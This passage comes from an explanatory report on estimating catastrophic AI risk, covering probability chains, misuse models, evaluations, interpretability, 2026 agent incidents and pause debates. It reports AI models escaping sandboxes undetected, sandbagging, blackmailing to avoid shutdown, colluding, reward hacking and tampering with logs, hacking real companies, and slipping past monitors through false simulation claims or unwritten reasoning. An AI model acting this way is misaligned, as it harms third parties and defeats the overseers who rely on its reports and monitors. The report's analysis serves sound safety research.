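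Two common simplifications make totals like this too low. One is to treat the steps as independent. A model that has learned to fool the monitoring software could benefit from that at every step. The other is to leave out paths that nobody has thought of, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge doing this for simplicity.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind for loss of control. It covers the period up to 2070, and the probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier steps having come true.

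| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
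| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5% is lower than Carlsmith's *P* because it includes the chance that nobody builds such AI by 2070. Without the first two steps, the product is about 10%. That is above the 8% threshold for existing people in Bostrom's model with realistic death rates and safety progress of 10% a year. Rapid progress in AI raises Carlsmith's total by making the first step more likely. If the first step is 95% likely and the other steps are unchanged, the total is 7.5%.

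People who disagree moderately about every step can reach very different totals. Suppose an optimist gives the six steps 50%, 70%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 90%, while a pessimist gives them 95%, 95%, 70%, 90%, 70% and 95%. Their figures for any one step differ by at most a factor of 3.5, but the optimist's total is 0.5% and the pessimist's is 38%. In Carlsmith's own estimate, steps 3 and 5 have the most room to rise, and his total would be 32% if both were certain. Raising step 6 would barely change the total, because it is already close to 100%.

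In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the steps, but small changes to them would be enough to produce that increase. For example, raising step 1 to 85% and steps 3 and 5 to 50% gives 10.5%.

Carlsmith also discusses the worry that multiplying a long chain of probabilities biases the result, usually downwards. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier steps came true. Suppose two steps both depend on whether alignment is hard, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard, each step is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Each step is then 50% likely overall, so a careless estimator multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the second step becomes 82% likely, so the correct estimate is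 50% times 82%, or 41%.

Understating one's confidence in each step can have a similar effect. Someone who is practically certain of ten steps but cautiously assigns 90% to each ends up with a combined probability of 35%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse and every catastrophe after 2070.

To check for this bias, Carlsmith tried shorter versions of the argument and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps didn't determine the estimate, though the same person with the same beliefs produced both results. The opposite bias also occurs, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, as when AI researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI by any route. Splitting a story into steps makes people notice how many things have to go wrong. The method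 is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree, and the total probability it produces deserves much less trust.

### A model of AI misuse

Analysts have more to work with when the danger is people using AI to do harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One concerns criminal gangs that steal and encrypt the files of small and medium-sized companies, then demand a ransom. Without help from AI, they estimate the yearly damage as

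10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The 6.4% comes from another chain. Most of its steps are likely to succeed, but the gang needs all of them to work. For example, a gang that has broken in has a 70% chance of gaining administrator powers and later an 80% chance of encrypting the files. Some of the other inputs are very uncertain because criminals don't report data on their own activity, such as the number of gangs of this type, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

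To account for AI, the researchers used two public tests of hacking ability. They asked nine security experts how each input would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given test problem, then asked again for harder problems. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five different kinds of security expert.

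In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The amounts are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers imply yearly damage of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as large. In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts thought it would hinder skilled attackers. Another part of the reduction comes only from the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which lowered the average by cutting out rare, very large losses.

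Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They also leave out any improvement in defences and assume attackers can get past the safeguards on AI models. But people can check their model against actual losses, which they can't do with a survey about extinction. If the model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly changed, some part of it would have to be wrong.

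### What a measured input looks like

Most inputs in the cyber model are opinions about what a test score means for real criminals. In biology, researchers have replaced one such opinion with a measurement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off.

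Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that this result does not rule out a benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

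That range can be used directly in a risk model. If a novice without AI had a 1% chance of completing the laboratory step, a novice with AI would have about a 1.4% chance, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 2.6%.

The trial also shows how far off expert estimates can be. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The AI group's actual completion rate was about a fifth of the forecast. But the predicted ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's, 2.25, is still inside the plausible range. So the trial is stronger evidence that experts underestimated how hard the work is than that they overestimated how much AI helps.

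A risk model needs more than this one number. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which would be an obstacle for a real attacker. But they were novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same AI. The result is also out of date, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Anyone using it now should extend the range upwards or run the trial again.

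### Why loss of control is harder to model

SaferAI's researchers intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but have so far applied it only to cyberattacks. One difficulty is that loss of control has no past losses to use as a baseline. Ransomware gangs existed before AI could help them, so an analyst can start from the damage they did and estimate how much AI adds. No AI has ever taken power from humanity, so the baseline would be zero, and multiplying it by any increase in capability would still give zero. Murray and colleagues have the same problem with entirely new kinds of cyberattack, which they say need a different approach.

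A second difficulty is that the AI's own aims are among the biggest unknowns in estimating the risk of loss of control, and an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A ransomware gang's motive is well known, so the main question is what AI enables the gang to do. Researchers can answer that by giving AI to some people and not to others.

The steps are also less independent. A criminal group might be good at breaking into networks but bad at laundering money. An AI capable enough to escape its developer would probably be good at avoiding shutdown too, and it could look for the path its developers had guarded least. In the invented example above, the chances of escaping and surviving for a month should probably rise together.

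Breaking the problem into steps is still worthwhile. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so a finding about whether models seek power, for instance, bears on a particular step. But governments may add up only the risks that analysts have managed to model and treat the sum as the total risk. Misuse would then dominate the estimate just because it is easier to measure.

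### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that it isn't. The total risk has two parts:

(risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a mistake adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the risk. The total is about 10,000 times what the physicists calculated.

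Making the calculated risk smaller would not noticeably lower the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Even using that figure, the total would still be one in 100,000 with the same allowance for error.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Weapons physicists made a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. Their model left out the contribution of one type of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout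 killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for the earlier American collider had a flaw too. It used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk for the case where the analysis is flawed.

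The correction works differently for AI because the estimates are so much higher. A one in a thousand chance of error would barely change a *P* of 10%, but nobody should be that confident in an argument about superintelligence. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 30%. If *P* would then be 1%, the total falls from 10% to 7.3%, and if it would be 50%, the total rises to 22%. Doubt about the argument can raise or lower a middling estimate, but it can only raise a tiny one. The sceptics' median in the 2023 debates was 0.12%. A 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong, with a risk of 10% in that case, would raise it to 1.1%. On the impersonal view, that is enough to justify waiting, again assuming safety progress of 10% a year. The sceptics could fairly reply that their figure already allows for the chance that they are wrong.

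The same formula shows what it would take to end a halt that lasts until superintelligence is safe. Suppose a government required *P* to be below 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be 10% if the developer's safety argument were flawed. The chance of a flaw would then have to be below 1 in 1,000, and no one could expect a single new argument to be that reliable. Two arguments, each with a 3% chance of being flawed, would be enough if they were independent and either one could establish safety by itself. The LHC's defenders, for example, expected any black holes to evaporate at once, and the old stars were evidence of safety even if that theory was wrong. For AI, two arguments that both relied on a model behaving honestly under test would not be independent.

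## What tests, model internals and incidents show

Any safety argument about superintelligence has to start from evidence about existing AI systems. Developers can test these systems, try to read their internal computations, and investigate incidents. All three methods produced new evidence in 2026, mostly about models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR's June progress report (2026) treats ability and tendency as separate questions because a loss of control requires both. A model that could take over a data centre but never tries is safe, and one that tries but always fails is safe at least until its abilities improve.

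Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, illustrate the difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an early version without the usual safeguards try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that in the weakest sandbox 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without alerting the monitoring software, up from less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about one run in six.

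According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it when nobody had told them to escape. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. The two sets of tests used different sandboxes, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that the newer model is better at escaping and much less inclined to do it unprompted.

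Passing a capability test shows that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or it may have done badly on purpose (sandbagging). METR therefore also sets open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and considers what is noticeably absent from the outside world. For example, if agents could already run large frauds with no human help, banks would probably have noticed.

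Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested the tendencies of frontier models by having them act as agents in high-stakes simulations. Models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar work a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. These case studies show that training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but we can infer little from them about how often it happens in ordinary work.

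Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a company that runs a million tasks a day would get about 100 cases. That fault rate would be manageable for most products, but if a system were capable of taking over, one case might be enough for it to do so.

### Tests that a model can recognise

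Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes good results harder to trust because the model may give the answers the testers expect. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect safety tests.

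This could in principle account for all of Anthropic's improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never went outside its sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise did so in 39% of scenarios, the same rate as Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, Anthropic would have measured a rate of 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% is higher than the 92% assumed here.

The improvement could be real despite this calculation, because AISI ran a different test, a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and Mythos 5 may also have recognised some of its tests. But the published rates alone are not enough to tell a better-behaved model from a more suspicious one. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

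A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. When Anthropic re-created one of its 2026 incidents in a simulation, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. A model may behave better than usual if it treats a scenario as a test of its conduct, but worse if it treats the scenario as a fiction in which no one can be harmed. Correcting a test score for this suspicion requires knowing which effect is stronger.

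Making tests more realistic could help, but giving agents real internet access can cause real harm. AISI used to allow access in its hacking tests because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions were sensible, but they may make the tests easier to recognise.

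Developers also monitor models at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the written reasoning where that model plans its next steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this method relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

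Models used to need written reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems. If a model can also plan harmful actions without writing anything down, a monitor that reads its reasoning will miss the plan. The mathematics result is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that models can plan sabotage without written reasoning.

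AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires extended reasoning. In the sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Strong models have begun to get past monitors more often, as people who doubt human oversight would expect, but mainly where the defences were weak.

### What interpretability can read

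A model's internal computations might be reliable evidence even when its behaviour and written reasoning are misleading. The model turns its input into an output through a long series of steps, each producing thousands of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts.

One simple tool is a probe. A researcher records a model's activations while it processes statements known to be true and statements known to be false, then fits a formula that separates the two sets of activations. The formula can then score new activations, such as those recorded while the model describes its own work. The researcher can also strengthen or weaken a pattern in the activations to see whether it affects the model's behaviour.

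Access to a model's internals has helped people find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour, so interpretability was not solely responsible.

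The evidence from a real incident is weaker. During a test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 broke into real computer systems while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic examined the model's activations and found that they "weakly suggested" that some of these statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The written reasoning alone would have supported a more innocent explanation. The activation evidence would not have been enough by itself, and Anthropic reached its harsher judgement by combining it with experiments on the model's behaviour.

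Showing that a model has no hidden aims is much harder than finding one. A probe detects roughly what it was trained to detect, so one trained on simple lies may miss deception by a model that also deceives itself. Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large network, and a dangerous aim could depend on the part they can't explain. They can measure how often a method finds aims that other researchers have planted, but aims that arise by accident in training may look different.

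Even a fairly good audit would leave a lot of doubt about whether a model has a hidden aim. If 20 of 100 models had one, and an audit found half of those and never raised a false alarm, it would pass 90 models, of which 10 (11%) would still have a hidden aim. To get that share below 1 in 1,000, the audit would have to find more than 99.6% of hidden aims. No published method comes close to demonstrating that detection rate.

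### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the task. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later investigated why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during the week of 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack.

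The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the scoring program worked, which makes the incident a case of reward hacking on a very large scale. That motive explains the timing, since the agents already had a cheat and needed the scorer to accept it. An early report in The Decoder, based on OpenAI's account, had described the incident as an attempt to steal the answers.

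The case is alarming because of how far the agents went for a score. They worked together although they were supposed to be isolated, and they attacked a company outside the exercise. But the investigators found no sign that the agents were mainly pursuing money, computers or lasting control. About 500 agents took no part in the attack, and at least one refused to join after concluding that the attack was malicious.

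The team spent only six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and mostly studied a single week. The agents' records were also unreliable, because 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. The team's account of the agents' motive is therefore a reconstruction. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers trace the worst ones back to their causes in training. Without such investigations, outsiders can tell that the agents were pursuing the score, but not which part of their training made them so persistent.

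### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and in August the company found a fourth case. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

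All four happened in capture-the-flag hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | As a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real |
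| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | As a copy of the internet, until it realised that the internet was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely |

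Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July the company called the cases closer to operational failures, since the models had written that they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also told Congress that the configuration error explained the cases better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from that claim. By 31 August, the company blamed both its security and two faults in its models (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It said the models reasoned toward conclusions that let them continue, and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

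The change came from a closer study of the transcripts, in which researchers edited the evidence at a chosen point and let the model continue from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the internet was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being far into the task made it more likely to misinterpret it.

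The same method made another case look worse. The research model had stopped its attack by itself, which seemed reassuring, but in most reruns it continued. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic also re-created Mythos 5's situation to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had not found the problem in its pre-release tests of Mythos 5 because it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Part of the repair is therefore to test for a failure that has already happened.

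Safeguards that were switched off during the exercises would have helped. Anthropic found that its newer live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, and that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because it also accepted the model's false claim that it was in a simulation. People who worry about using AI to supervise AI fear this kind of failure, since a second model adds little protection if it finds the same excuses convincing as the first.

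Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration error cannot be blamed. It reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

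### A warning of takeover, or badly built tests

Amodei, who called for pacing partly because of the Hugging Face attack, argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

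Security specialists were more inclined to blame the tests. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from the Anthropic case, arguing that people asked the models to hack, removed their safeguards and failed to isolate them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports a similar view, that neither company's models would have attacked anyone without prompting and that it is still unclear whether models are escaping on their own.

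Poor isolation explains why the attacks reached real companies, and Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened without an internet connection. But poor isolation doesn't explain why the models took advantage of it. If the set-up alone explained their behaviour, different models in the same set-up should behave alike, but in Anthropic's re-creation the rates were about 80% and 30%. The test-design explanation also fits the OpenAI case less well, because the agents there broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated and then attacked a company outside the exercise.

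The incidents are also incomplete evidence of takeover risk. In Anthropic's cases, each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did. The OpenAI agents did coordinate and tamper with records, which a takeover would require, but they did so for a score. None of the models had to survive determined attempts to shut it down.

Together, the incidents support the premise that training can produce models that pursue a score or a task well past what people intended. They are weaker evidence that models seek power in general, but the Hugging Face attack shows that agents can acquire access they were never given to get something as trivial as a test result. Greater ability would make that behavior more dangerous even if the agents' aims stayed the same.

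### How far an incident should move an estimate

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about how much it should change their estimate of *P*. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are

old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

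Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence built with present methods. They then learn that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers made it clearer that the targets were real. If they think such a result had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, they should double their odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. Someone who started at 50% and accepted the same two estimates would go to 67%.

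AI agents broke into a company during a test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems that pursue the wrong target, so they could have given such an event a 90% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think that what an AI can do depends on its access, and they could have given a 90% chance that careless companies would let one cause this kind of trouble. The break-in is then equally likely under both views, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Both sides can correctly say they expected it, but the bare fact that it happened leaves the odds unchanged.

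The details of an incident are therefore usually more informative than the headline. Findings that only one side expected are also more informative. If newer models could not distinguish a test from real life, continued good behaviour would favour the optimists, while a return to an 80% rate of harmful actions would favour the pessimists. Forecasters should write down their probabilities before seeing such results, because almost any outcome seems predictable afterwards.

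Counting related incidents separately is an easy mistake. If each of Anthropic's four cases doubled the odds, a person who started at 10% would end at 64%. But all four involved the same company, the same outside partner and the same kind of configuration error, so after the first case the others were much less surprising. Treating them as a single observation would give 18%. The right answer is probably between the two, and much closer to 18%.

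### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Companies have to combine all this evidence when they decide whether to keep using a model. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the previous rating, in February, was "very low" and that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents.

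The report divides misalignment into faults that Anthropic knows about and faults it might have missed. It also separates faults that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere from those that would appear only in certain situations. For each kind, it argues that the fault is unlikely, that it would do little harm, or that safeguards would probably contain it. The report does not claim to have proved that the models are aligned, and later evidence appears to weaken some of its main claims.

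| Claim in the report | Later evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | AISI found that newer models, including one from OpenAI, solve much harder problems without written reasoning |
| Known misalignment would probably do little harm | The incidents were more severe than the behaviour Anthropic had reported before, though they stayed within narrow tasks |
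| Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | The scan of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity |
| Unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations would probably do little harm | Tests before release missed how Mythos 5 behaved in an unfamiliar kind of exercise |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Live monitors caught the behaviour in later trials, but one type of monitor accepted a false excuse |

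The third claim rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. These four kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine both the experience with earlier models and the current tests. The report lists such evaluation awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

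It also discloses some awkward facts about Anthropic's conduct. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and how much training exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. If a model earns higher scores for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning whether or not it reflects how the model decides. That would weaken every safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning.

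METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe of this kind. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

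METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A company that can block a review has little basis for citing it as independent approval, but in this case the criticism was published.

Anthropic and METR agree on a low rating for different reasons, which makes their agreement less reassuring because those reasons will not hold equally well as models improve. If a model is safe because its aims are good, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do enough damage, each improvement removes some of that protection. The models in METR's review were already three months old when it was published. A low rating for July 2026 can therefore coexist with a high *P* for superintelligence.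 To keep the rating low for much stronger models, Anthropic would need evidence that METR did not find in the report, either about the models' aims or about Anthropic's ability to contain them.

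## What the time gained would be used for, and what delay would cost

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, quoting the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start a very fast round of recursive self-improvement were well monitored, had the right aims and could align their successors.

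Patel's question is a good one because a halt lowers *P* only if people use the time to learn something.

### Work that could fill a pause

Amodei argues that current models are worth studying, unlike those of 2023. He writes that working on alignment with the older models felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and he also wants to give the public time to debate how to use AI.

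Only some of the proposed work needs more capable models than today's.

- **Security.** Companies can protect their weights from theft without any new model. Paul Christiano's estimate of six to 12 months for this is one of the few deadlines anyone has attached to a pause.
- **Public deliberation.** This needs no new model either, but it has no natural end.
- **Monitoring.** Developers can build monitors for current models, but may have to rebuild them if stronger models write down less of their planning.
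- **Alignment.** Current models provide plenty of reward hacking and recklessness to study. Other faults may be too rare or mild to notice until models improve.

A long pause would therefore help the last two less and less as researchers ran out of new things to learn from the same models. Patel's condition that the models be able to align their successors also implies pausing late, close to the point where progress becomes very fast.

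### What automated researchers have achieved

AI could do much of the safety work itself, which would raise *k*. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

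The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's results and perfect results, taking the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

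The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents did better than the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

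The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is good evidence that automated research is fast and cheap, but weaker evidence that agents have better ideas.

A second experiment came closer to what a frontier company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

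So *k* may be high for faults that people already know how to measure. Suppose *P* is 20%, half of it from faults that existing tests can detect and half from faults they can't. If automated researchers remove nine tenths of the detectable half each year and none of the rest, *P* falls to 11% in the first year and 10.1% in the second, then hardly changes. Safety work would remove 45% of the remaining risk in the first year, but less than 1% in the third.

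Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Agents can't work on a fault that has no test, and some faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which makes each experiment slow.

### When the research looks better than it is

It would be worse if people believed that *P* had fallen when it hadn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to sabotage it. Since nobody can safely run the decisive test on a superintelligence, researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. People are unreliable at this, so an AI trained to win their approval learns to make the mistakes they don't notice.

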